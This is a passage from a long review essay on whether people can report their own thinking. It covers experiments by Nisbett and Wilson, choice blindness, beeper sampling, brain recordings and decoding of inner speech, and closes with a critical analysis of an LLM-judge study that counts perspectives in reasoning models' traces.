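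Nisbett and Wilson describe a test of that prediction that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file answered questions such as how a woman's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

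| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Participants were very accurate about their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but so were the observers (.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting an accurate report as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Without this control, researchers can easily mistake common sense for self-knowledge.

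The correlations are less decisive than they look because each appears to rest on only five pairs of averages, one pair per fact. With five pairs, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant. Averaging also removes differences between people. If the coffee put off one participant and appealed to another, and both knew it, the averages would not show that they knew. Critics who reanalysed the data objected to the statistical tests and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own processes.

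### What the questions asked for

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the findings but thought the experiments had asked people for information that was never in their memory. In one of their examples, participants took electric shocks after swallowing a placebo. Those who expected the pill to cause palpitations tolerated four times as much current, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. The experimenter then told each of them that he had taken more shock than average and asked why. A participant cannot remember why he differed from people in another group, because he never made that comparison. The question prompts him to come up with a theory instead.

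The same argument applies to the stockings. A shopper who compared the knit and the sheerness can report having done so, but if she never thought about position, she has no such thought to recall. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on this experiment, takes the argument further. It separates the process of deciding from what caused that process to go one way, and holds that introspection is only supposed to reveal the process. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it does not help a researcher who wants to know why shoppers chose the right-hand pair.

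Ericsson and Simon also complained that the questions came too late. Nisbett and Wilson dispute this, saying that in almost all the research they described, people answered immediately, often within seconds. Even asking quickly may not be enough, because later comparisons found forgetting or invention in retrospective reports on every task examined.

Both sides cited an older experiment by Norman Maier as support. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the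 hint. For the others, the step may have passed too quickly for them to remember it.

That is a reasonable explanation of the omissions, but it does not explain Maier's other result. He showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, a swinging cord. All of them credited the useless hint, which looked more like the solution, and denied that the swinging cord had helped. They gave the wrong cause rather than just forgetting a step.

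Ericsson and Simon are on firmer ground with reports made during a task. Critics of verbal reports often cited an experiment by William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp, in which people sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put about 72% of cards in the right pile but stated a correct or nearly correct rule on only 48.4% of trials. They seemed to know more than they could say. But with two piles, someone who is guessing is right half the time. If people knew the answer on a share k of trials, then

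0.718 = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 0.436.

This is close to the share of trials on which they stated the rule. When Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials. People can evidently say what they are about to do and what rule they have in mind. This doesn't show that the rule led them to the choice, because someone could pick a pile first and then state a rule that fits.

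### When people beat the observers

The observer test went largely unmet for decades, but Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, report a clear pass. Across five studies, they had people choose between options that differed in several respects, as homes to rent differ in price and size. In the simplest model of such a choice, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes,

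V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is how good the option is on one attribute and each w is how much the person cares about it. Some people use shortcuts instead, such as ignoring all but one attribute, so the researchers also fitted models of those. They then compared the process that best fitted each person's choices with that person's own account of it.

The average correlation between the weights people reported and the fitted weights ranged from .57 to .86 across studies. Morris and colleagues also found that between a third and a half of participants described their overall method entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Participants were more accurate than informed observers, so common theories about how people choose cannot fully explain their accuracy.

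These results conflict less with the stockings experiment than they seem to. The attributes were part of what people had to compare, so people had good reason to attend to them. Nisbett and Wilson, by contrast, admit that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, though they add that they were bad at predicting which details would matter. Their experiments show that people can be confidently wrong, but not how often people are wrong in ordinary life. In 2002, Wilson conceded that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

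The observer test and the finding that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of its own truth have held up well, but the general claim that people have no access to how they decide has not held up well.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individual false explanations. They showed people photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the rejected photograph instead. A man who had picked a dark-haired woman might explain, without noticing the swap, that he preferred blondes. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

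*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports that when people's chosen option was swapped for one they had rejected, they missed the swap in 79.6% of cases and explained the choice they hadn't made. In interviews afterwards, 84% said they would have noticed such a switch. Johansson's group found the same effect in a supermarket, where shoppers explained why they preferred a jam or tea while tasting the one they had rejected.

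This experiment can show that one person's explanation is false on a particular occasion, whereas the stockings experiment depends on a difference between groups. If someone chose a dark-haired woman and cites blonde hair as the reason, that explanation is false. Other explanations are harder to judge. "She has a nice smile" might be the real reason for the original choice and also be true of the other face.

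Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided the participant in describing how she had chosen. With this guidance, people detected the swap in 80% of cases, almost exactly reversing the proportions. The researchers agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that people can gain access to this "through specific mental acts".

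These two results show that people can report poorly partly because they are unpractised or poorly interviewed, so a failure under ordinary questioning does not establish that the information is gone. The results do not show that guided explanations are accurate, because a person only has to remember which face she picked to detect the swap. Talking carefully about the choice could strengthen that memory without her learning anything about why she made it. A useful control would have people spend the same time describing the faces without discussing how they chose. The experimenter could also manipulate a cause of the choice, such as the position of the photograph, and see whether guided participants identify it.

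An interviewer also provided the help on the spot, so the result is weak evidence of how well a trained person would do alone. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), who defend the method, accept in *On the possibility and reality of introspection* that a single person's report may be flawed if researchers take it as a complete and objective description of her cognitive processes.

### Whether training makes reports of a moment trustworthy

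Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their studies did not rule out accurate reports if an experimenter interrupted a process as it happened, told people to watch it carefully and coached them in introspection. Hurlburt's beeper method does all three. Participants also only have to describe what was in their experience at the beep, not what caused it.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that this is enough, because he thinks people are often wrong even about their current experience. For instance, many people believe they see most of the scene in front of them clearly, which is a mistake about what seeing is like rather than about a hidden cause. If they look straight ahead while someone moves a playing card in from the side, the card gets surprisingly close to the centre before they can identify it.

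In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tried to settle how far to believe such reports by studying a single case. A woman they called Melanie wore a beeper to sample her experience. They interviewed her about the samples, then argued at length about how much of her account to believe. They still disagreed at the end, with Hurlburt fairly optimistic about such reports and Schwitzgebel pessimistic.

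They agree on more than this suggests, because Hurlburt also distrusts people's general claims about their experience. He has seen such claims fail among his own participants. Jane's samples contained far fewer words than she had estimated. Donald described himself as mostly anxious, but his samples contained a good deal of anger, often at his children, and he denied the pattern until the researchers showed him the samples. Hurlburt takes these cases as a reason to ask people about particular moments instead of relying on questionnaires.

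A sceptic can accept the gap and still doubt the person's next report, because the gap shows that a sincere person can be badly mistaken about her own mind. Even so, the samples are probably closer to the truth, if only because they rely less on memory.

As one check on the interviews, two researchers separately interviewed the same participants and coded their samples. Their codes agreed well, though two interviewers with the same training could share the same mistakes. Another check involved a participant called Fran, who said that her mental images had no foreground or background. Hurlburt showed her the well-known drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. Most people see one and then the other, but Fran said she saw both at once. Her answer fits her earlier description, but it is also a self-report. A task that she could do well only if the description were true would be stronger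 evidence.

### People who report little inner speech

In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan tested 46 adults whose questionnaire answers indicated little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot of it. If the reported difference is real, the first group should do worse than the second on tasks that most people do by silently saying words, and about as well on tasks that don't depend on inner speech.

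The low group did worse on two of the four tasks. They remembered fewer words from short lists, and they had more trouble judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed, as "sock" and "clock" do. The groups did not differ in switching between tasks, although earlier research had suggested that people silently remind themselves what to do next. They also did not differ in how categories affected their judgements of pictures.

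The selective pattern is encouraging because if the low group had been less motivated or generally less able, they should have done worse on every task. It also suggests that the questionnaire measures something that matters beyond the questionnaire itself. But the lack of a difference in task-switching needs an explanation. People who report little inner speech may use another strategy there, or inner speech may matter less for switching than researchers had thought.

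Critics have questioned whether such results show that anyone lacks an inner voice. A low score means that a person reports little inner speech, and Jane's case shows how much such a general report can differ from the samples. Rhyming and remembering words also depend on skill with the sounds of words, and people who are weak in it might do badly on both tasks and notice less speech in their heads, without either causing the other. Someone could also silently rehearse a list without experiencing it as a voice. The tasks give independent evidence of a difference in how people handle words, but they can't show what either group's experience is like. Sampling the same participants' experience with a beeper would at least test whether the questionnaire had sorted them correctly.

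### What to ask, and what to test

A researcher can generally ask a person what she was attending to, but should run an experiment to find out what caused her answer. Someone who has just solved the bat-and-ball problem can usually say that she first thought of ten cents, added up the total and then changed her answer. Her report is most believable if she gives it during the task or right afterwards, in answer to an open question and with specific details.

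She is much less able to say why ten cents came to mind, whether different wording would have prevented it, or whether she would have found the error without talking to herself. The answers depend on what would have happened under other conditions, and she solved the problem only once. A researcher can answer these questions by varying the wording, or by preventing some people from talking to themselves, and comparing the results. If the researcher also asks her, an observer who knows only the problem should answer the same questions. Her answers are evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that they are more accurate than the observer's.

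## Recording inner speech from muscles and brain

People who talk to themselves silently still use parts of the brain that control speech, and sometimes their speech muscles tense slightly. Researchers can record both without relying on the person's description. These recordings could serve as the second record that Titchener and the Würzburg psychologists lacked, but to find out what a signal means, researchers have to match it with something else, usually an instruction they gave or the person's own report.

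### What the instruments pick up

Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to detect electrical activity in the lip and face muscles, and can follow changes within thousandths of a second. It would be the obvious way to record inner speech if John Watson had been right that inner speech is a whisper faded to silence. Vissers, Tomas and Law (2020) summarise the evidence in *The Emergence of Inner Speech and Its Measurement in Atypically Developing Children*. In experiments by the Soviet psychologist Sokolov, people's speech muscles became tenser when a task was hard or unfamiliar. In later studies, muscle activity rose when people silently recited something but not when they pictured something non-verbal, and lip activity was higher when they dwelt on negative thoughts than when they relaxed. The recitation result is more informative, because people who relax probably also relax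 their faces. None of these results identifies the words people were saying silently, let alone shows whether two viewpoints were involved.

Functional MRI (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the activity of nerve cells by about three to five seconds. In the studies described here, the scanner imaged the brain about every two seconds, in cubes about three millimetres across. Someone can think "no, hang on" and correct herself in less time than the scanner takes to produce one image.

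Electrodes on or in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are much faster and more local, so Martin, Iturrate and colleagues (2018) focused on them in their review, *Decoding Inner Speech Using Electrocorticography*. The finest electrodes pick up the firing of nerve cells close to the tip. But electrodes on or in the cortex require brain surgery, so studies have only a few volunteers, typically people with paralysis. They also cover only small patches of cortex.

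### A conversation in the scanner

Early scanning studies of inner speech mostly had people silently repeat a word or sentence, or judge how a word sounds. In *The brain's conversation with itself*, Alderson-Day, Weis and colleagues (2015) studied inner speech that was closer to a conversation. They scanned 21 people and excluded two who had moved too much. Participants imagined five settings, each as both a dialogue and a monologue. In three of the settings, they talked to a relative on the phone or left the relative a voicemail, answered a job interviewer or gave a presentation, and chatted with a teacher at their old school or made a speech to the students. The other two settings were a documentary and a meeting with the Prime Minister. Each time, participants read the instruction for ten seconds and then kept up the inner speech for 45 seconds.

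The researchers compared the two versions with each other because rest is a poor comparison. People may well talk to themselves while resting, as Alderson-Day and Fernyhough mention in their review. For each person and each cube of brain, the researchers subtracted the activity during monologues from the activity during dialogues. They then tested whether the average difference across people reliably differed from zero. The subtraction should largely cancel out what the versions shared, such as silent wording and imagining a school or office.

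Dialogue produced more activity than monologue in the left and right superior temporal gyri, ridges near the ears involved in hearing and speech. It also produced more activity in parts of the left frontal lobe, and in the precuneus and posterior cingulate, which lie near the midline towards the back of the brain. No area was more active during monologue.

One possible reason is that imagining a conversation requires some idea of what the other person would think and say. To test this, the researchers had the same participants look at short cartoon stories and pick the right ending. Some stories depended on a character's intention, such as pointing to ask whether a seat was free, and others on physical events, such as a football breaking bottles. The researchers then looked for brain areas that were more active during dialogue than monologue and also more active for stories about intentions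 than for stories about physical events. At their stricter threshold, they found one area of 15 voxels (less than half a cubic centimetre) at the back of the right superior temporal gyrus.

This spot is close to an area that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's beliefs. Studies have also linked this part of the brain to divided attention, and to changes of perspective that involve no other person. Alderson-Day and colleagues included a third task to address this, in which people pictured something like a train from the outside and switched to the inside on cue. Switching produced no detectable difference from holding a single view, so the task could not rule out these other explanations. The overlap fits the idea that people model the other speaker's mind, but it is not strong evidence for it.

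To check whether participants were talking to themselves at all, the researchers had 20 other people do the task in a mock scanner and rate their experience. Inner speech got similar ratings in the dialogues (71%) and the monologues (73%), while other people's voices were more vivid in the dialogues (44% against 19%). When participants had to repeat days of the week aloud, their ratings for inner speech dropped from 72% to 32%, while those for visual imagery barely changed. These results suggest that the task did produce inner speech, though they again rely on self-report.

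The mock-scanner group also counted how often they had switched perspective, voice or role, averaging 1.65 times in a dialogue and 0.40 times in a monologue. Many of the 45-second dialogues therefore seem to have had only one or two changes of speaker. The instructions also didn't call for disagreement. Imagining a conversation with an aunt about a holiday counts as dialogue in this study, but the person may never have considered two views of anything.

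### What a group average leaves open

The result is an average over 19 people, and it doesn't follow that everyone showed it. For a comparison like this one,

t = √n × (mean difference / standard deviation of the differences),

where n is the number of people. At the overlap with the cartoon task, t was 4.59, so the average difference was about 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about one person in seven would show no difference or the opposite one. The real share is probably higher, because researchers report the places where the difference came out strongest.

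Going from a scan back to a thought is harder still. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an area is active in 80% of internal dialogues and 40% of other moments, and that dialogues make up 10% of moments. When the area is active, the chance that a dialogue is going on is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36) = 0.18.

The area would be twice as likely to be active during a dialogue, but an observer who inferred a dialogue whenever it was active would still be wrong more than four times out of five. Even a correct guess wouldn't reveal how many turns the dialogue had or what either side argued.

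### Whose voice, and who is speaking

In *The ConDialInt Model*, Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues (2019) objected that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. Participants used one voice in the monologues and several in the dialogues, and they also went from speaking to being spoken to. The extra activity could come from imagining a different voice, imagining that somebody else is talking, or both.

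The ConDialInt model treats inner speech as ordinary speech production that stops early. A speaker settles on a message, puts it into words and sounds, and plans the movements of the mouth. If she stops after settling on the message, her inner speech is highly condensed. If she stops just before the muscles move, she experiences an inner voice, because the brain predicts how the planned movements would sound. If the model is right, EMG should miss condensed inner speech, because it stops before any muscle movements are planned. The model's name stands for condensation, dialogality (whether other speakers are involved) and intentionality (whether the person means to do it).

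Grandchamp and colleagues introduced 24 French speakers to an avatar with a very high-pitched voice, to separate the imagined voice from the imagined speaker. In the scanner, participants saw a word and a picture, such as a ball, and had four seconds for the task. In one condition, they silently defined the object in their own voice, starting with "This is something". In another, they did the same in the avatar's voice. In a third, they imagined the avatar telling them "Here is a typical image of a", followed by the name of the object.

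Changing only the voice made no significant difference to brain activity after correction for the many places tested. Without the correction, the avatar's voice was associated with somewhat more activity on the right side of the brain, a result the researchers call statistically fragile. Being addressed by the avatar clearly increased activity in the right parietal lobe, and in the precuneus and posterior cingulate on both sides, compared with speaking in its voice. The earlier study also identified the precuneus and posterior cingulate, which suggests that imagining another speaker affects these two areas more than imagining a different sound does.

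This comparison is also imperfect because the tasks differed. Participants had to make up a definition when they spoke in the avatar's voice, but only had to finish a stock sentence when the avatar addressed them. The researchers simplified the sentence to make this condition easier, but participants still found it the hardest of the three. Some of the difference may therefore come from the sentence used or the effort required.

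Grandchamp and colleagues also distinguish between voices and viewpoints, which is important for studying internal dialogue. Two speakers can express a single view, and one speaker can raise an objection and answer it in her own voice. Both scanning studies varied the speakers but not whether the viewpoints differed, so neither has recorded what happens in the brain when someone argues with herself.

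### Speech on request and speech that just happens

All of these conditions involved inner speech on request. Grandchamp and colleagues added a fifth, in which people let their minds wander for 30 seconds and then marked on a clock face when they had been thinking in words. They reported verbal thought for about 36% of the time on average, with a range from 4% to 67%. Mind wandering produced more activity on the right side of the brain and less in left temporal areas than deliberate definitions in their own voice. But the analysis used the whole 30 seconds, about two-thirds of which contained no reported words, and people who reported more verbal thought did not show more activity than people who reported less. It is therefore doubtful that this comparison isolates spontaneous inner speech.

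Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand*, got much closer by using Hurlburt's beeper in the scanner. Five people in Berlin were first scanned while following written prompts, such as "to say 'elephant'", for seven seconds each. They then practised describing beeped moments in daily life for at least four days. Finally, they returned to the scanner for nine 25-minute sessions with no set task and four beeps per session. Straight after each session, interviewers who did not know what the scans showed discussed the beeped moments with them. Of the 180 moments collected, 52 included inner speech.

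The researchers examined the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is important for producing speech, and Heschl's gyrus, which contains the first part of the cortex to process sound.

| | Left inferior frontal gyrus | Heschl's gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Inner speech on instruction | More active | Less active |
| Spontaneous inner speech | No clear change | More active |

The opposite results in Heschl's gyrus appeared in all five people. If the direction were due to chance, all five would show this pattern about one time in 32, so the small sample is less of a problem than it seems.

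The beeps could have affected the first analysis, which compared the 52 moments with the background level of activity, because sounds activate Heschl's gyrus. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing beeped moments with each other. Three raters picked out 20 moments in which inner speech clearly dominated and 85 in which it was clearly absent, and Heschl's gyrus was again more active during the inner speech. Blood oxygen changes slowly, so it is harder to exclude the effects of what happened just after the beep. For example, someone who had been talking to herself may have replayed the words in order to write them down.

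Hurlburt and colleagues suggest that some of the frontal activity during instructed speech may come from reading and obeying the instruction. They also concede that, with five participants, they may have missed a frontal effect in spontaneous speech. Grandchamp and colleagues found frontal activity during mind wandering, though their participants had much less training in reporting it. The two studies can't settle whether spontaneous inner speech involves frontal activity, but the difference in Heschl's gyrus is a good reason not to assume that a brain pattern learned from instructed speech will recur when people talk to themselves unprompted.

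### Turning signals into words

Decoding attempts to recover what someone is saying from brain activity alone, mainly to help people who can no longer speak. Most systems have people try to speak aloud, and *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* reports that the fastest decodes about 78 words a minute. Inner speech is harder to decode. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* describes two people with implants in a region of the parietal lobe who silently said one of eight items, six of them real words. In live use, the decoder picked the right item 79% of the time for one person and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

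In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who could no longer speak clearly because of a stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. One could move only his eyes. Each had four to six small grids of electrodes in the brain, and the useful signals came from the strip of cortex that controls speech movements.

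The researchers began with seven one-syllable words. A simple classifier compared each new recording with earlier recordings of each word and chose the most probable word w:

P(w | x) ∝ P(w) × p(x₁ | w) × p(x₂ | w) × …

Here the x's are measurements from the electrodes. For one participant, a 68-year-old woman, the decoder identified 72.6% of silently spoken words and 97.9% of words she tried to say aloud, compared with 14.3% expected by chance. The patterns for a given word were similar in both cases but weaker in inner speech.

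Decoding whole sentences takes several steps.

1. The equipment samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Software reduces this to two numbers for every 10 or 20 milliseconds: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly tracks nerve cells firing, and how strong the signal was.
2. For training, participants silently say sentences shown on a screen, so the researchers know the intended words. Kunz and colleagues collected up to an hour of this and added earlier recordings of attempted speech.
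3. A neural network learns to estimate which speech sound the person is producing at each moment.
4. A language model, which here means a table of how often words follow one another, helps turn the sounds into likely words. In outline, the software looks for the sentence W with the highest value of log P(x | W) + λ log P(W), where the first term measures the fit to the brain signals, the second measures how ordinary the sentence is, and λ sets the balance.
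5. The winning words appear on a screen while the person is still in the session.

Researchers score the output by its word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count the substituted, missing and added words, and N is the number of words in the correct sentence. Three of the participants tried this. With a vocabulary of 50 words, their error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of them also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%. At the upper end, the text needs more than one correction for every two words.

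### When nobody asked for words

Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. The 68-year-old woman memorised a row of three arrows and reproduced the directions with a joystick. Many people would silently say something like "up, right, up", and the researchers could decode each position in the row better than chance from a speech area. They could not when there was only one arrow, or when she had to copy three connected lines, which she could more easily remember as a picture. The signal was stronger when they told her to remember the arrows in words than when they told her to use images. These controls make inner speech a convincing explanation, at least for her. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only once she had started to respond.

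In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour. The decoder's numbers tended to rise during the count, but they did not rise when the researchers ran the same analysis on unrelated silent sentences. The decoder could output only number words, so producing numbers is not itself evidence of counting, but the rise is decent evidence that it detected some of the count.

The decoder performed much worse on open-ended thought. Participants were asked to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when they were asked to think about something, but most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish the decoded sentences because they couldn't tell whether the output matched what anyone had been thinking.

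The work also raises a privacy concern, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech could partly decode inner speech. The signals for the two differ in one consistent way, which seems to reflect the intention to speak aloud. In tests on stored recordings, the researchers trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, and it still recognised attempted speech. For a system that does decode inner speech, they tried a silent password, and the system correctly identified whether the user had said it 98.75% of the time.

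Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, used fMRI, which needs no surgery but is too slow to follow single words. They recorded people listening to many hours of stories and fitted a model that predicts brain activity from the meaning of the words. They decoded new scans by having a language model propose possible continuations and keeping those whose predicted activity best matched the scan. The output was usually a loose paraphrase of the original words. The method had some success when participants silently told themselves a story, but it needed their cooperation.

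### From words to an argument

Recovering an argument would take much lower error rates than these. If a decoder got each word right 74% of the time, in line with the best large-vocabulary result, and its errors were independent, it would get a ten-word sentence completely right only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). This is only a rough guide, because real errors tend to come in clusters. Arguments also often depend on short words such as "no", "but" and "not", and losing one of them in decoding or paraphrase can turn an objection into agreement. The language model also favours ordinary wording, so it may turn a fragment into a sensible sentence that the person never thought.

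Even if a decoder recovered every word of someone's inner speech, researchers could not simply count the viewpoints in it. If it picked up "ten" and then "five" from someone working on the bat-and-ball problem, she might have changed her mind, or she might have been comparing two answers she remembered. The signals that Kunz and colleagues decode seem mostly to reflect how the words would sound or feel to say, so "ten cents" might look much the same whether she was proposing it or rejecting it. Researchers would still have to judge who objects to what, and raters already disagree about that when they listen to people thinking aloud. The transcript would also miss any thinking she did without words.

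A researcher could try to train a decoder on viewpoints directly. Volunteers might silently defend one answer, switch to the other on a signal, and repeat this enough times for a classifier to learn the difference. The signal would supply the missing labels, and using the same words for both answers would stop the classifier from relying on vocabulary. But the volunteers would again be thinking on request. Before using the decoder to count viewpoints in ordinary thought, researchers would need to test it at random moments against careful interviews, and Hurlburt and colleagues' results suggest that it might well fail that test.

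## Counting perspectives in a written reasoning trace

A reasoning model produces a written trace, so researchers can count the viewpoints in the text without using electrodes. They still have to decide what counts as a viewpoint. Kim and colleagues published the instructions they gave their LLM judge, along with several coded traces, so readers can check what the numbers refer to.

### Getting the trace

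The two reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are open, so anyone with enough computing power can run them and save the whole trace. Some providers of closed models show only a summary, which is little use for counting perspectives because it probably leaves out the false starts and second thoughts that a coder is looking for.

Kim and colleagues ran six models on 8,262 problems from standard tests of logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following, which produced 49,572 traces. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The first model in each pair is a reasoning model. The second shares its base model but is instruction-tuned, meaning that its developers trained it to carry out requests but not to reason at length first. The other two models were instruction-tuned Llama models.

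Instruction-tuned models don't normally write a trace, so they were prompted to reason step by step before answering. When asked to rewrite "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", DeepSeek-R1 proposed one version after another and found fault with several, while DeepSeek-V3 wrote a past-tense paragraph saying it had considered some synonyms and chosen "hurled". An account of a finished decision would contain fewer objections than working notes even if the same person wrote both, so some of the gap between the models may come from the difference in genre.

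### Two codebooks

The main judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each trace and returned a count for each of four conversational behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the judge counts | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answering | The text poses a question and later answers it | "What if...? Then..." |
| Perspective shift | The text moves to a different idea, assumption or approach | None given |
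| Conflict of perspectives | The text disagrees with or corrects another perspective | "No, actually..." |
| Reconciliation | The text combines or resolves conflicting views | "So perhaps both are true if..." |

The judge also applied an older scheme, which the sociologist Robert Bales published in 1950 for describing how people behave in small groups. Kim and colleagues sorted its twelve roles into four groups:

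- giving suggestions, opinions or orientation (information and clarification);
- asking for suggestions, opinions or orientation;
- positive roles, which are agreeing, showing solidarity and releasing tension, for instance by joking;
- negative roles, which are disagreeing, showing tension and showing antagonism.

Some of these roles mean something different when there is only one speaker. "Shows tension" includes expressing uncertainty, so a model that writes "I'm not sure" counts as taking a negative emotional role. "Shows antagonism" includes asserting oneself, and in the rewriting task the judge gave DeepSeek-R1 a point for antagonism when it wrote of its "final choice" of sentence.

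The judge also applied the conversational codes very liberally. In one Countdown trace, the small model tries a combination of numbers, finds that it "equals 163, not 14" and moves on. The judge counted this as a question and answer, a perspective shift and a conflict of perspectives. The passage contains no question, and nobody had claimed that the numbers made 14. The judge was more or less following its instructions, which treat trying something and reporting the result as a question and answer. But with this coding, a model that guesses wrong many times will look argumentative.

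The two codebooks also define questions differently. In DeepSeek-V3's traces, the judge found an average of 3.07 instances of "question and answering" but only about 0.01 instances of asking for anything. Nearly all of the "question and answering" must therefore have been something that doesn't count as asking under the Bales scheme.

### What the judge found

Longer traces have more room for every behaviour, and some problems invite more discussion than others. To allow for both, the researchers fitted an equation for each behaviour:

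Yᵢⱼ = βₘ + γ log(Lᵢⱼ) + μᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Y is 1 if trace j on problem i shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. L is the number of words in the trace, βₘ is the effect of the model that wrote the trace, and ε is the error. The term μᵢ accounts for differences between problems, so the equation compares models on the same problem.

The first two columns of this table give raw counts per trace. The other two give the adjusted difference, in percentage points, in the share of traces where the behaviour occurs more than once.

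| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 count | DeepSeek-V3 count | R1 minus V3, adjusted | QwQ-32B minus Qwen, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answering | 6.74 | 3.07 | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 3.47 | 1.09 | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 3.19 | 1.50 | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 1.97 | 0.61 | +19.1 | +34.4 |

All the adjusted differences are statistically significant except the one for conflict of perspectives in DeepSeek-R1, which is 1.2 points (95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.7, p = .127). The main text reports the other three differences for DeepSeek-R1, but this one appears only in a supplementary table.

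The omission matters because conflict is the behaviour closest to an internal debate, and the paper presents debate as characteristic of reasoning models. QwQ-32B shows much more conflict than its relative. DeepSeek-R1 has more conflicts per trace than DeepSeek-V3, but after adjusting for length there is no good evidence that its traces are more likely to contain at least two. A noisy measure is unlikely to explain this, because the judge agreed with a human rater more closely on conflict than on any other behaviour. The cut-off hides some information, because a trace with two conflicts counts the same as a trace with ten.

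The result also depends heavily on whether the equation used to adjust for length has the right form, because the traces differ so much in length. DeepSeek-R1 made about 58 statements per trace across the three giving roles, and DeepSeek-V3 made about 15. Dividing each model's average number of conflicts by its average number of statements gives about 5.5 conflicts per 100 statements for DeepSeek-R1 and about 10 for DeepSeek-V3. This comparison is crude and should be treated with caution, because a judge that has to give one total for a very long text may well undercount. But it suggests that DeepSeek-R1's traces are not especially dense with conflict.

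Other differences are much clearer on the same crude measure. By the judge's counts, DeepSeek-R1 questions itself, voices doubt and agrees far more often than DeepSeek-V3. Per 100 statements, it asked for something about 5.8 times compared with 0.1, expressed tension 6.6 times compared with 1.0, and agreed 6.2 times compared with 1.2. It disagreed only slightly more often, 4.4 times compared with 3.3.

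The published result for negative roles fits this description. After adjustment, DeepSeek-R1 was 16.2 points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to show them, and QwQ-32B was 45.0 points more likely than a related model. But about 60% of DeepSeek-R1's negative acts and about three-quarters of QwQ-32B's were expressions of tension, and nearly all the rest were disagreements, with almost no antagonism. The category mostly records doubt, so "negative emotional roles" is a poor name for it.

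Kim and colleagues also found more conversational behaviour on harder problems. The judge counted about six conflicts per trace on graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on simple true-or-false logic expressions. This would fit Charles Fernyhough's idea that people talk back and forth with themselves mainly when they are struggling. One exception was a set of logical deduction problems that had the lowest difficulty rating but averaged 3.1 conflicts per trace. These counts are also not adjusted for trace length, and harder problems probably get longer traces.

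### When one role meets another

A monologue can contain plenty of questions or plenty of statements. In a conversation, one would expect both. Kim and colleagues measure this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of traces that contain both roles divided by the number that contain at least one:

J = n(both) / n(either).

Suppose that in a sample of 100 traces, 95 include giving information, 40 include asking for it, and 38 include both. The number with at least one is 95 + 40 − 38 = 97, so the index is 38/97, or about 0.39.

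That is almost the same as the 40% of traces that include asking, because almost every trace includes giving information. The two figures are usually close when one role is nearly universal, so the index for asking and giving adds little to the share of traces with asking. The index also doesn't measure order. A trace with a question in its first line and an unrelated fact in its last counts as having both.

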